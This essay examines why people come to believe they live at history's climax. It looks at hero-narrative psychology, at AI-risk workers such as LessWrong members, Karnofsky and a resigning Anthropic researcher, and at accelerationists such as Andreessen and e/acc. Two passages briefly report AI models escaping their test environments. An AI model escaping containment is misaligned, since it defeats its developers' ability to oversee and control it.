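Most people have to search their memories to find a quest and a legacy, but people who believe they live in a decisive age find both in that belief. The news that time is running out is their call to adventure, and their quest is to bring humanity through the danger. Other believers are their allies, whoever causes or ignores the danger is their adversary, and everyone born afterwards is their legacy.

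Imagine a chemist who loses her job at a paint company at the age of 38 and goes to work testing drinking water for a small city. She could tell the story of her career in either of these ways:

| Element | An ordinary career | A part in a decisive age |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonist | A careful chemist who likes to be useful | One of the few people who understand what is coming |
| Shift | The paint company closes her laboratory | She learns that this decade will decide whether civilisation survives |
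| Quest | Clean water for one city | Getting humanity through the crisis |
| Allies | An older colleague who trains her | A worldwide movement |
| Challenge | A manager who keeps cutting the testing budget | A complacent society, of which the manager is one example |
| Transformation | She learns to argue in meetings | She gives up a comfortable life and learns to face the truth |
| Legacy | Fewer children with lead in their blood | Every later generation |

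She does the same work and has the same argument with the same manager in both versions. The ordinary story takes her years to earn, and she won't know how it ends until the test results improve, but she can have the heroic one the day she joins the movement. The heroic story also makes failure easier to bear, because a hero is supposed to meet resistance.

Campbell's original plot is closer to the second version. The supplementary materials to *Seeing your life story as a Hero's Journey increases meaning in life* summarise his 17 steps, including one in which heroes accept the adventure after "realizing they are the only hope" and another in which they help to save the world. The seven elements require neither step. Someone who gets their idea of heroism from myths and films might therefore feel that testing a city's water isn't heroic enough.

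Political movements offer recruits heroic roles. In *Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness* (2024), Cohen, Leong and colleagues studied recruitment videos by the militant group ISIS. Some appealed to a duty to protect Muslim communities. Others showed ordinary people discovering their potential through extraordinary action, a plot the researchers compare to a Western action film. The 34 people who rated the videos thought the heroic ones would do more to help the group recruit.

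An earlier and larger study, *EEG distinguishes heroic narratives in ISIS online video propaganda* (Yoder, Ruby and colleagues, 2020), had more than 230 participants and found no significant overall difference after correcting for the number of comparisons. Participants in both studies were also guessing whether the videos would help ISIS recruit other people. So we know that ISIS offered its recruits heroic roles, but it is less clear that this persuaded more people to join.

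### Heroes without a climax

The main objection to this explanation is that people can see themselves as heroes without believing they live at the climax of history. Participants in the retelling experiments found more meaning in their own jobs, families and setbacks, though nobody told them that they lived at a special time. Three of the researchers make much the same point in Scientific American's *To Lead a Meaningful Life, Become Your Own Hero*. They match Frodo's journey in *The Lord of the Rings*, element by element, with that of a young woman who moves to Los Angeles and starts a business. Readers "might never save the world on a massive scale", they write, but can still be heroes in their own lives. Becker's hero systems also allowed for modest lives.

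One of the three, Kurt Gray, had a similar experience. He told Nautilus that during a period of depression, nothing he could imagine doing seemed epic enough. A movement to save humanity would have been an obvious remedy. Instead, he began to wonder whether he could tell his life story differently, and he got over the crisis while accepting that raising children isn't the same as saving the world.

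Believing in a decisive age may also supply the parts of the story that contribute less to a sense of meaning. In Scientific American's *Psychology researchers know why The Odyssey transcends time* (2026), Rogers says that challenge and transformation best predict how meaningful people find their lives. For the chemist, the belief mainly makes her quest and legacy bigger. She still has to change as a person, and she could do that just as well by standing up to her manager. But joining a movement can change a person's whole outlook, and many converts would probably call that a transformation.

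Some people may do better without a heroic story. Daniel Newark, who studies decision-making at HEC Paris, and a co-author argued in 2025 that strong self-narratives can hold people back, for instance when they see themselves as victims. He suggests that people can also find meaning by committing to an activity for its own sake or by paying attention to what is around them. These alternatives would suit Strawson's Episodic people, who don't experience their lives as stories.

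To connect heroic stories with the belief that one lives at the climax of history, researchers would have to show that wanting a heroic part changes what people think about history. Showing that believers tell heroic stories about themselves would not be enough.

Researchers could adapt the retelling exercise by asking participants afterwards how decisive they think the present is. If people want a heroic part and an ordinary life can provide one, those who have just retold their lives should have less need to believe they live at the climax of history, and so believe it less strongly. If thinking of oneself as a hero makes people look for a drama to match, they should believe it more strongly. Researchers would need about 325 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on meaning in the fifth study.

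### Boredom, regret and the search for heroes

Nobody appears to have run that experiment, but some psychologists have studied whether people become more interested in heroes when their lives lack meaning. Coughlan, Igou and colleagues (2017) reasoned that boredom makes people feel that what they are doing is pointless, which leads them to look for meaning elsewhere. They found that people who were easily bored searched more for meaning in life, and that those who searched more thought more highly of heroes such as Martin Luther King. The study was correlational, so it can't show that boredom caused the admiration.

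In *On the Existential Road From Regret to Heroism*, Igou, van Tilburg and colleagues (2018) looked at whether people want to be heroes themselves. In a survey of 111 people, those who felt more regret were somewhat more likely to say they wanted to act heroically and have others see them as heroic (a correlation of 0.21). They then ran an experiment in which 230 people wrote about either the biggest regret of their lives or an uneventful day.

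Writing about a regret increased people's search for meaning by 0.29 standard deviations. It also seemed to make them keener to act heroically, by 0.25 standard deviations, but this result just missed statistical significance. The effect was stronger among people who tended to see themselves favourably. Because the comparison group remembered an ordinary day, any painful memory might have had the same effect as regret.

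People who want more meaning don't necessarily need a large cause. In the experiments in *Can Boredom Help?*, bored people became more willing to help others, especially when the help seemed very meaningful. Volunteering at a local food bank could be enough. The kind of hero may also matter. *Alleviating state boredom through search for meaning and affirmation of workplace heroes* found that people's workplace heroes, unlike their personal heroes, neither affected how meaningful their lives felt nor relieved their boredom.

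None of these studies tested whether bored or regretful people are drawn to crises or think their own time is decisive. The closest evidence is still Kaslon, Abeyta and Routledge's experiment on students' sense of meaning. Earlier research cited by Igou and colleagues suggests that people searching for meaning rely more on political ideologies, some of which predict a final struggle. But it also suggests that these people become more nostalgic, and nostalgic people may well think the best times are already over.

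## People who work on AI risk

AI risk workers are people who research, fund or campaign on catastrophic risks from AI. Many hold all three parts of the climax belief. They think choices over the next few years could settle humanity's future, that extinction is one possible result, and that their own work might help prevent it.

People who work on AI risk also write a lot about their own minds, which makes them a good group in which to look for the four motives. Some of this writing is testimony about what the writers themselves felt, which deserves some trust, although it comes only from people who chose to speak up. Some is observation of colleagues and friends. A lot of it, from members of the group as well as critics, is speculation about why other people believe what they do, which can be right but isn't evidence.

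### An insider's account of fear

Much of the early discussion of AI risk took place on LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was one of the first people to argue that AI could destroy humanity. Valentine has twice asked members of the forum's community to consider whether something besides AI is frightening them. Valentine joined that community in 2011 and worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking.

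In late 2022 he described his worst period, in 2015 and 2016. Everything had felt "epic", and even how the workshops disposed of their rubbish seemed to affect whether humanity would survive the coming decades. At other times he fell into despair and wondered whether he was relevant at all. Significance quest theory would predict both feelings, since a cause that makes dull tasks important also gives people a new reason to feel insignificant.

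Valentine instead thought that some people think hard to distract themselves from an old pain they can't bear to feel. They fix on a danger in the outside world, and the pain then seems to be about that danger. Planning how to avert the danger never relieves the pain, so they plan more. He compared this to alcoholism and advised people to "get sober" by paying attention to fear as a feeling in the body. As a test, he suggested that anyone whose body is in a state of emergency over something they can't affect within minutes is not seeing their situation accurately. He said repeatedly that he wasn't denying the danger from AI.

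Some readers recognised themselves. One had spent a lot of time brooding about AI strategy as a form of escapism, and found that being able to stop was a key step towards making progress on the problem. Another had worried about nuclear war and environmental collapse long before AI, and eventually decided that these worries came from not wanting to die. A third had watched friends compete over who was more worried, because they saw worry as a sign of cleverness.

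Others said that their experience was nothing like this and that they still expected AI to wipe out humanity. One complained that the argument would work against anything people care about, including a baseball team. Another attacked the test about minutes. Suppose you are locked in a room without water, and the door has a five-digit combination lock. Trying all 100,000 combinations at one a second would take nearly 28 hours, so you have every reason to hurry even though no single minute matters much. (A third reader replied that a pounding heart wouldn't help you do it.)

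These replies show that the pattern Valentine described exists but isn't universal. They don't show how common it is, because the people who replied were those with something to say about it. Someone who feels better after facing an old pain also can't know that the pain made them believe in the danger. Valentine and at least one reader who found his advice useful still think the danger is real, even after the emotional reward for believing it has gone.

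### A check-in date of 2028

In June 2025 Valentine returned to the subject in *Consider chilling out in 2028*. His parents had lived through predictions of unbreathable air and overpopulation, and his father thought, much like Becker, that people who can't face their own deaths turn real problems into threats to everything. Valentine had come to doubt that death explained it all, and suggested very early trauma instead. An infant whom nobody held might grow into an adult who communicates distress by describing a horrifying world. Other people's agreement would feel a little like being heard, but it wouldn't provide the comfort the infant lacked, so the descriptions would get worse.

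He likened the result to a Shepard tone, a sound that loops but seems to rise forever. If he was right, people in 2028 would be saying that AI had taken slightly longer than they expected but was now very close. He asked the community to agree in advance to stop and reconsider its focus on doom if 2028 felt "basically like" 2025.

The most forceful reply was that he had picked the wrong year. One commenter said that most people he knew with fairly short forecasts thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and that about 80% of the predictions on record would still be open in 2028. Another pointed out that a quiet 2028 would be evidence about when very powerful AI will arrive, but little evidence about how dangerous it will be.

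Valentine answered that he was instead asking what people would expect to see if distress were driving the talk of doom. That is a good question, but his own test doesn't answer it, because rising alarm fits both accounts. He expected things to look ever more dire by 2028. The commenter who thought he had picked the wrong year expected the same, but on the grounds that AI would keep accelerating. Valentine also admitted that a community free of the problem might find it hard to prove that it was.

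The test may no longer be useful anyway, because recent events make early 2028 unlikely to feel much like the middle of 2025. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment.

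### Death and deadlines

The fear of death is easy to find in the community's writing. *Varieties of Doom* describes LessWrong as driven by the "age-old quest to defeat death" and says the enemy in its stories is time. Many members hope advanced AI will cure ageing, which is a wish for literal immortality.

But this wish gives people a reason to want AI sooner. Suppose someone who expects to live another 40 years thinks that AI built now has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of letting them live for centuries. If they cared only about their own survival, they would accept a short delay that made the AI safer but oppose a pause of several decades, because they would probably die during it. An AI risk worker who supports a long pause on those odds is putting other people's survival ahead of their own chance of escaping death. Someone who thinks the risk is 90% has no such conflict,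 since a pause is also their best hope of staying alive.

People who are nearly certain of extinction are also hard to explain with terror management theory. The theory predicts that secular people will resist the idea that everyone will soon be dead, but these people accept it. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a post suggesting that humanity aim to "die with dignity", and Valentine says he now hears the same attitude around him, along with doubts about having children and saving for retirement.

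The need for an ending may affect which forecasts spread more than it affects what forecasters think. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes how AI might overtake humanity within a few years, became far better known than most predictions. Yet one of its writers said in the discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028* that a footnote on the scenario's front page gave the team's real estimates as somewhat later than 2027. Readers who want the story to end soon will remember the date in the title and miss that footnote. Another commenter thought that forecasts with early dates attract more attention, whether or not it is sensible to concentrate on them.

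The same writer had since pushed his estimate back by about a year, to a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and called it "really nice, psychologically" to see the date move further away. Someone who mainly wanted to live at the climax of history should have been a little disappointed. This is one person's report about a small change, but reactions like this distinguish wanting to be safe from wanting to matter.

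### Heroic responsibility

Yudkowsky also gave the movement an unusually demanding idea of heroism. In his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which introduced many readers to his ideas, Harry explains "heroic responsibility" to Hermione. A student who reports a problem to a teacher has done what the school expects, but a hero would still consider it her own failure if the teacher didn't solve the problem, even if she had followed the rules and tried her best.

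Some of the community's habits suggest that people saw themselves as heroes. Valentine recalls that the workshops gathered impressive people but turned none of them into Ender Wiggin, the boy who saves humanity in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*. He also says that members called outsiders "NPCs", or non-player characters, the figures who fill the background of a video game while the player has the adventure. These observations come from a single disaffected witness, but they fit the idea of a heroic self-story better than anything else in the record.

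Not everyone wanted to be a hero. In *The Importance of Sidekicks*, a LessWrong post from 2015, a nurse wrote that she would much rather help a hero than be one. She felt she had to defend this preference, which suggests how strong the expectation was. One of the readers who rejected Valentine's account in 2022 said that, as a matter of taste, he preferred stories about building new things to stories about preventing disaster, and was disappointed that reality didn't match his preference.

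Heroic responsibility doesn't require a decisive age either, since a nurse could feel it towards a single patient. Someone who already feels responsible for whatever goes wrong may simply look for the worst thing that could go wrong and work on that. In that case, they start with a sense of duty and conclude that the age is decisive by working out where that duty leads.

Another contributor to the 2025 discussion had worked about as hard as he could since 2015, sometimes 70 hours a week. He said he would work about as hard if he expected powerful AI five years sooner or 15 years later. He called the work building "world-saving infrastructure", so he may well see himself in a heroic role. But he doesn't seem to need to believe the climax is close.

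The idea can also make people miserable. Anna Salamon, another founder of the rationality workshops, wrote that she had talked with hundreds of people who were coming to take a drastic AI transformation seriously, and guessed that this was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some stopped believing they were allowed rest or free time. In one of her examples, a person who used to buy hot cocoa occasionally now wonders whether doing so proves they don't care. Someone who adopted the belief for its emotional rewards would be worse off, at least at first.

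### Nausea where the theory expects excitement

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has made one of the most careful cases that we may be living in the most important century. In 2021 he put the chance of developing AI that transforms the world at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. Someone who wanted to live at the climax of history would presumably have enjoyed reaching this conclusion.

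Karnofsky describes a different reaction in *Call to Vigilance*, the last essay in the series. He says the natural response to a business that might be worth a billion dollars is to rush ahead, but the idea of the most important century makes him "somewhat want to vomit" and then need to sit down and think. He feels urgency but also confusion, and says he is underqualified and ignorant about what to do next. He declines to issue a call to action because it is often unclear which actions would help and which would do harm. He advises readers to do what is clearly useful now and put themselves in a better position to act later.

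This counts against the simplest version of the theory, that people adopt the belief because it feels good. It also fits badly with a heroic story, in which the hero knows what the quest is. Karnofsky offers readers a form so that organisations can find them when a suitable job comes up, and he admits that this is less satisfying than signing a petition.

Karnofsky's description of his mood is weaker evidence against a need to matter. A soldier who volunteers for a dangerous mission can feel sick with fear and still want to be admired for going. The same essay describes the dim outlines of the most important events in humanity's past or future, and imagines what people billions of years from now will see as the headlines about our era. Few ideas could make a reader's choices seem more significant. A person can find such a thought nauseating and still not want to give it up, so we can't tell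 from Karnofsky's description whether any part of him liked it.

### The charge of quasi-religion

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also thinks that AI could lead to catastrophe. But in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he warned against "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the risks. He thought that some of the least sensible people had become prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action without enough evidence. He considered the backlash predictable. In a footnote, he criticized people who treat AI as a prophecy of salvation in the same way.

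Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that "quasi-religious" is an ad hominem label that lowers the status of anyone more worried than Amodei without addressing their arguments. He blamed the backlash mainly on people with money and power at stake, whose own language he considered worse, citing the investor Marc Andreessen's description of AI as the "Philosopher's Stone". He added that the future is bound to sound like science fiction if companies really are building machines more capable than people. He conceded that the worried side had made mistakes, including the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

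Amodei's own essay also shows that someone can tell a dramatic story about AI and still reason carefully about it. He writes that humanity is entering a "rite of passage" that will test who we are as a species. He can feel "the clock ticking down", and he imagines the same story playing out on thousands of worlds, each facing its hardest and final challenge when it learns to make machines that think. Kermode could have used this as an example of a moment that gets its meaning from the end. But Amodei also says that AI may not advance as fast as he expects and that the dangers may not materialise. Dramatic language therefore proves little, and a reader who wants to know which AI risk workers are thinking religiously would have to look at how they treat contrary evidence. Amodei doesn't name the people he accuses of thinking this way, so his charge is difficult to check.

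The religion scholar Robert Geraci made the comparison in more detail in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argued that popular books about robotics and AI by writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. These writers are dissatisfied with the present world and the mortal body. They expect a new world to replace the old one soon, and people to enter it in better bodies, in this case by copying their minds into machines.

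Geraci's subjects mostly looked forward to what they described, so his argument fits AI accelerationists better than AI risk workers, but parts of it apply to both groups. Many AI risk workers expect a break in history within their lifetimes, brought about by a being far more powerful than humans, and some think the only possible outcomes are extreme abundance or death. They belong to a fairly small community that has read the same texts and thinks most people haven't understood what is coming.

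People who work on AI risk differ from religious believers in the apocalypse in what they want and what they think is certain. In most religious versions, God has settled the outcome, the faithful survive, and nobody tries to stop it. AI risk workers mostly think that the outcome is open, that being right won't save them, and that people should prevent the disaster. In this they are more like campaigners against nuclear weapons. They also give probabilities and revise them. In the mid-2000s, one contributor to the 2025 discussion first estimated that superhuman AI would arrive between 2035 and 2045. By 2018 he had largely dropped this forecast because progress seemed too slow, but he took it up again after the models behind ChatGPT appeared. He did change his mind in response to evidence for several years, while the movement he followed still believed, though a skeptic could point out that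 he returned to his original forecast.

Two groups can tell similar stories because they have the same needs, because one grew up hearing the other's stories, or because a powerful new kind of mind would in fact change everything. Even a perfect resemblance would therefore not establish people's motives. The comparison is most useful for raising questions, such as whether AI risk workers whose lives lack meaning hold their beliefs about AI more firmly than their colleagues do.

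### Rewards for sounding the alarm

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and thinks fears of extinction are unrealistic, offers a more ordinary explanation. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch, he lists what people and companies can gain by raising alarm. They can easily get attention. Investors may conclude that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Regulation may burden competitors, and a company can present itself as the safe alternative, or "play savior", as Ng puts it.

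Ng then describes how this could change an individual. A researcher makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI, receives some praise, and makes a stronger statement next. After a few steps the researcher feels obliged to stay consistent with their earlier statements, so they keep going even if the praise stops.

Ng says he has seen people go through the first part of this, so his account is partly observation, but he gives no names or numbers. Most of the incentives he lists explain why someone would say AI is dangerous, not why they would believe it. Only the pressure to be consistent explains how saying it could lead to believing it. Researchers could test his account by collecting the public statements of a few hundred AI researchers over ten years and checking whether those who got more attention for a warning became more alarmed afterwards than those whose warnings nobody noticed.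 They would have to allow for the progress of AI, which gave everyone new reasons for alarm during the same period.

He cautions that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he usually argues about the effects of policies instead. He also acknowledges an interest of his own, since he strongly favours open-source AI, which some safety laws might restrict.

### What a resignation can show

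Motives are easier to judge when acting on a belief means giving something up. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Huamani (2026). He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and staff have to stay for six before they own any of their shares in the company, so he gave up shares he could have kept by waiting two more months.

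Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and the timing supports him, because he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he accused that company too, and the slowdown he wants would hardly make it more valuable. Senior colleagues who stayed also confirmed what he said about their beliefs. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, as putting the chance above 10% within the next decade.

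Coxon almost certainly meant what he said. Even Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who attacked him harshly, grants in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that the belief "seems heartfelt". Goertzel also alleges there that Coxon had been worried about AI long before he joined either company and that an organised network helped to publicise his exit.

Knowing that someone is sincere doesn't tell us where his belief came from. Significance quest theory predicts that people who want to matter will make sacrifices for a cause their group admires, and publicly giving up shares is that kind of sacrifice. But a man who cared only about saving lives would have done the same, because a warning is useless if nobody hears it. Either motive would lead to a public resignation, so the resignation doesn't help us choose between them. A quiet resignation would have been more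 informative, but it wouldn't have been discussed.

The size of the audience doesn't help either. Coxon's post got more than 115 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who made a very similar complaint when he left OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Given these precedents, Coxon could have expected a lot of attention, but far less than he got. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he attributed the response to timing, since several AI systems had recently broken out of their test environments. Public anger about data centres had also been growing all year.

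His later actions are equally ambiguous. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that two months later he was urging a slowdown in a public conversation at Stanford. Someone who enjoys being important would accept such invitations, and so would someone who thinks that millions of people are in danger and have only just started listening.

If Goertzel's chronology is right, any motive for Coxon's belief would have influenced him much earlier, when he first met the idea and the people who believed it. By the time he resigned, he would have been acting on a belief he had held for years. The same is probably true of many AI risk workers, so their most dramatic decisions are a poor guide to why they came to believe.

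### Argument, expertise, friendship and pay

A person can come to believe that AI is dangerous without any of the four motives. They may simply have found an argument convincing. Amodei says that he and his co-founders were among the first to document that AI systems improve predictably as companies train them with more computing power. He concluded from this that machines may soon be better than people at nearly everything. Someone else might weigh the trend differently, but he could notice it without having any of those motives.

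Expertise could work in a similar way, since people who train AI systems have seen them behave in ways their makers didn't intend. But safety researchers' views are weak evidence that knowledge makes people worried, because worried people are more likely to become safety researchers. The views of specialists who chose their field for other reasons would be better evidence.

Friendship probably matters a good deal. Karnofsky believes that connecting with other interested people has been one of the biggest reasons anyone ended up doing this work. One of Valentine's readers said that much of his sense of social security had once depended on being the sort of person who worries about AI strategy, and that stopping would have frightened him. He was able to stop partly because he became more secure in other ways. This fits the evidence linking loneliness to extremist attitudes, although worrying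 about AI is hardly extremism.

A belief can also spread among friends without satisfying any need. Lichtenberg describes an information cascade, in which newcomers see that many sensible people already agree and reasonably give that agreement more weight than their own judgement. If the early members did the same, the agreement of a thousand people may rest on the thinking of a few dozen.

Pay can bias safety researchers in two directions. Researchers whose jobs exist because AI might be dangerous have a reason to avoid concluding that it is safe. Those employed by AI companies also have a reason to avoid concluding that AI is so dangerous that their company should stop. Income might therefore explain why someone settles on a moderate level of concern, but it can't easily explain Coxon's case.

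Nobody appears to have measured how much the need to matter contributes alongside these. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the field's culture in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), describing how online forums, forecasting and prize competitions helped to create a community with its own standards of evidence. But researchers do not seem to have published any survey, personality study or ethnography on whether AI risk workers feel a stronger need for significance than other people, let alone whether they felt it before they joined. Even a high score would mean little without a comparison group, because cancer researchers and human-rights lawyers may want to matter just as much.

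Researchers could test this in the introductory AI safety courses that many universities now offer. They could give applicants questionnaires on significance, loneliness and fear of death before the course begins, then ask a year later how decisive they think the present is and whether they expect to play a part. With about 175 people, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21, the stronger of the two that Wood and Hales found for extremism. If a course had more suitable applicants than places and chose among them by lottery, the researchers could also separate the effect of joining from the effect of being the kind of person who applies. If a need to matter predicted belief only among those who won a place, that would suggest that the need influences belief through the group. If it predicted belief equally well among those who lost, the researchers would have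 to look for its influence outside the course.

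## People who build and accelerate AI

Many of the people who build AI also think the next few years will decide humanity's future. Few of them have written about their own fears and wishes as frankly as the contributors to LessWrong. Most of their public statements are manifestos, essays aimed at governments and future employees, and remarks at product launches. These texts are a better guide to the rewards a story about AI offers its readers than to what the writer wanted.

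AI accelerationists think companies should build AI faster, often because they expect it to transform human life for the better. Not everyone who runs an AI laboratory agrees. Dario Amodei of Anthropic now wants the whole industry to slow down, although his company is among those moving fastest.

### A hero's journey that never ends

The technology investor Marc Andreessen wrote the best-known accelerationist text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). In it, he announces that he is "here to bring the good news" and ends with a list of patron saints.

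Andreessen borrows Joseph Campbell's plot by name. He says techno-optimists believe in "Undertaking the Hero's Journey, rebelling against the status quo, mapping uncharted territory, conquering dragons". His manifesto contains all seven elements that Rogers and colleagues took from Campbell. The protagonists are technologists, whom he calls conquerors. Their world shifted when society stopped glorifying technology, and their quest is to claim a new frontier. He invites readers to become allies against the challenge of stagnation, tells them to transform themselves, and promises a legacy of 50 billion people or more, with descendants living in the stars. These elements are so broad that a reader could probably find most of them in any long manifesto, but few writers name the plot they are using.

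The enemies Andreessen describes are mostly ideas, including "existential risk" and "tech ethics", which he thinks have demoralised society for six decades. He explains his opponents' views by their emotions too, saying that resentment and rage have led them to mistaken values.

The story in Andreessen's manifesto lacks the ending that Kermode thought people needed. Andreessen writes that markets and innovation spiral upwards for ever, compares them to a game that nobody finally wins, and says he believes in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse". He expects an "intelligence takeoff" soon, and he thinks society has to choose between growth and decline, but in his account the upward spiral has been running for hundreds of years. He holds only a weak form of the climax belief, which makes him a good example of someone who enjoys a heroic role without expecting history to end.

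### The few who can see

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes all three claims in the climax belief. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, the last part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he rejects both "doomers" and accelerationists and calls his own view "AGI Realism". He predicts that people will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, before the end of the decade, and he wants America to get there first. For those involved, he writes, "it'll be the most important thing we ever do". He expects AIs to be running the world soon afterwards, so he hopes humanity's "final stewardship" will be honourable.

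He recalls believing as a child that heroic scientists and calm leaders would step in when things became serious. Finding out that "there is no crack team coming to handle this" scared him most. He thinks perhaps a few hundred people understand what is about to happen, and that the fate of the world rests on them for the next few years. He tells his readers that the people trying to hold things together are "you and your buddies and their buddies". This puts his readers in the position of Campbell's hero, who learns that nobody else can do the job.

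Each member of a small group also has a much larger share of the significance. In the earlier invented example, each of 10,000 people accounted for 8,000 expected lives. If 300 people achieved the same reduction in risk, each would account for about 267,000.

Aschenbrenner says that the burdens of history are heavy and "I would not choose this". He opens with a quotation from the physicist James Chadwick, who realised in 1941 that a nuclear bomb was inevitable and was still taking sleeping pills every night 28 years later. Like Karnofsky's nausea, this counts against a simple wish for excitement but not much against a wish to matter, because being compared with Chadwick is flattering even though he was miserable.

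### On the side of the universe

According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, someone using the pseudonym Beff Jezos introduced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, on Twitter in May 2022. Two months later, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), who also used a pseudonym, explained the reasoning behind it in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

Jezos and bayeslord start from a theory in physics that matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more energy and disperse it. They see life as one such form, because living things make copies of themselves that use still more energy. Intelligence helps living things find resources faster, and in a capitalist economy resources go to the organisations that use them best. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" by helping to speed up this process and having faith in it. They call the limit of the process the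 "technocapital singularity".

This conclusion wouldn't follow even if the physics were right, because a tendency in nature is evidence of what is likely to happen, not of what we ought to want. One reader replied with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

Believers still gain a lot from the idea. A programmer at a small start-up can think of her work as part of what the universe has been doing since life began, and expect to be on the winning side. But the idea also implies that she isn't really needed, because the universe tends towards the same outcome whether or not she helps. Marxists who thought capitalism was bound to collapse had the same problem but organised anyway.

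E/acc also gives secular people a way to accept human extinction, an idea terror management theory predicts they will resist. Jezos and bayeslord have no particular loyalty to biological life, and they think intelligence must move into machines to spread to the stars. Anyone who counts those machines as heirs can hope for a legacy that outlasts humanity.

They add that nobody needs to worry about intelligent machines without consciousness, because evolution will favour conscious ones. Moynihan described a similar confidence among earlier Europeans, who assumed that the universe guaranteed the survival of reason. The claim is comforting and they give little evidence for it, as we would expect if they were reasoning towards the answer they wanted. But they also describe the text as notes they put together quickly, so haste could also explain the lack of evidence.

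### Being there to see it

On 9 July 2025 Elon Musk introduced Grok 4, a model built by his company xAI. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that Musk predicted AI far more intelligent than people would most likely be good for humanity. Musk said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Béchard (2025), in *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, quotes the same words.

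This comes close to a wish that might lie behind Blumenberg's examples, to be present for the most important thing that ever happens. But Musk said only that if a disaster was coming anyway, he would rather see it than miss it, not that he would accept one in order to watch it. Plenty of people with no influence over AI might feel the same. The word "reconciled" also suggests that he found this comfort after making up his mind about AI. He had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and at the launch he called the speed of progress "in some ways a little terrifying".

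The remark is more troubling from Musk than from a spectator, because someone who builds the technology could let his curiosity affect how much risk he takes with other people's lives. One sentence at a product launch can't show that Musk does this. *Reasonable and Unreasonable Men* (Leslie, 2026) argues that Musk's mind is "optimised for profitable action, not accuracy". If so, an offhand remark may tell us little about what he believes.

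### Living long enough to live for ever

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long hoped to survive until the singularity, when he expects people to merge with intelligent machines. He claims that anyone who lives to 2029 will have the chance to live another 500 years, according to *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, Soft Machines' review of Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025).

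The idea behind this is "longevity escape velocity". Suppose a woman can expect to live another ten years. If medical progress adds more than one year to her life expectancy every year, her remaining life keeps getting longer. Kurzweil was born in 1948, so 2029 would be just in time for him. The reviewer is doubtful, because American life expectancy stopped rising steadily in the 2010s and nobody has found a cure for the degenerative brain diseases of old age.

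Adam Becker, a science journalist and astrophysicist (not to be confused with Ernest Becker), thinks the fear of death drives much of what he calls the industry's "ideology of technological salvation". According to this ideology, every human problem is a technological one, solving it will make somebody rich, and technology will eventually free people from ageing and death. He told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that billionaires such as Musk and Jeff Bezos try to use their money to "run as far as they like from their fears". He thinks they keep accumulating wealth because they need control to feel safe.

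Adam Becker infers these fears from what famous men say and do, and the experiments that might have supported him have mostly failed to replicate. A reviewer of his book *More Everything Forever*, quoted by Book Marks, objects that most technologists aren't as narrow-minded as he sometimes suggests. His argument works best for Kurzweil, who talks openly about living for centuries.

The hope of immortality can't explain which side people take, either. Farrell (2025) notes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil want much the same future, but Yudkowsky thinks AI is likely to kill everyone before they can enjoy it.

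Longer life is also an ordinary aim of medicine. Heart surgeons work to postpone death, and nobody assumes that they are unusually afraid of it. Amodei's 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, *Machines of Loving Grace*, discusses longer healthy lives in the same passage as the defeat of smallpox. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives personal reasons for urgency. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. We don't need a theory of symbolic immortality to understand why he wants medicine to advance faster.

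This is a good defence of wanting to cure ageing, but it isn't evidence that anyone will do so by a particular date. A wish for longer life is most likely to distort the forecast.

Andreessen writes that if slowing AI leads to deaths that AI could have prevented, that is "a form of murder". The sums behind this view flatter accelerationists as much as the sums about extinction flatter AI risk workers. About 60 million people die each year. If we assume, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent every death, an engineer who brought it forward by one hour would save almost 7,000 lives.

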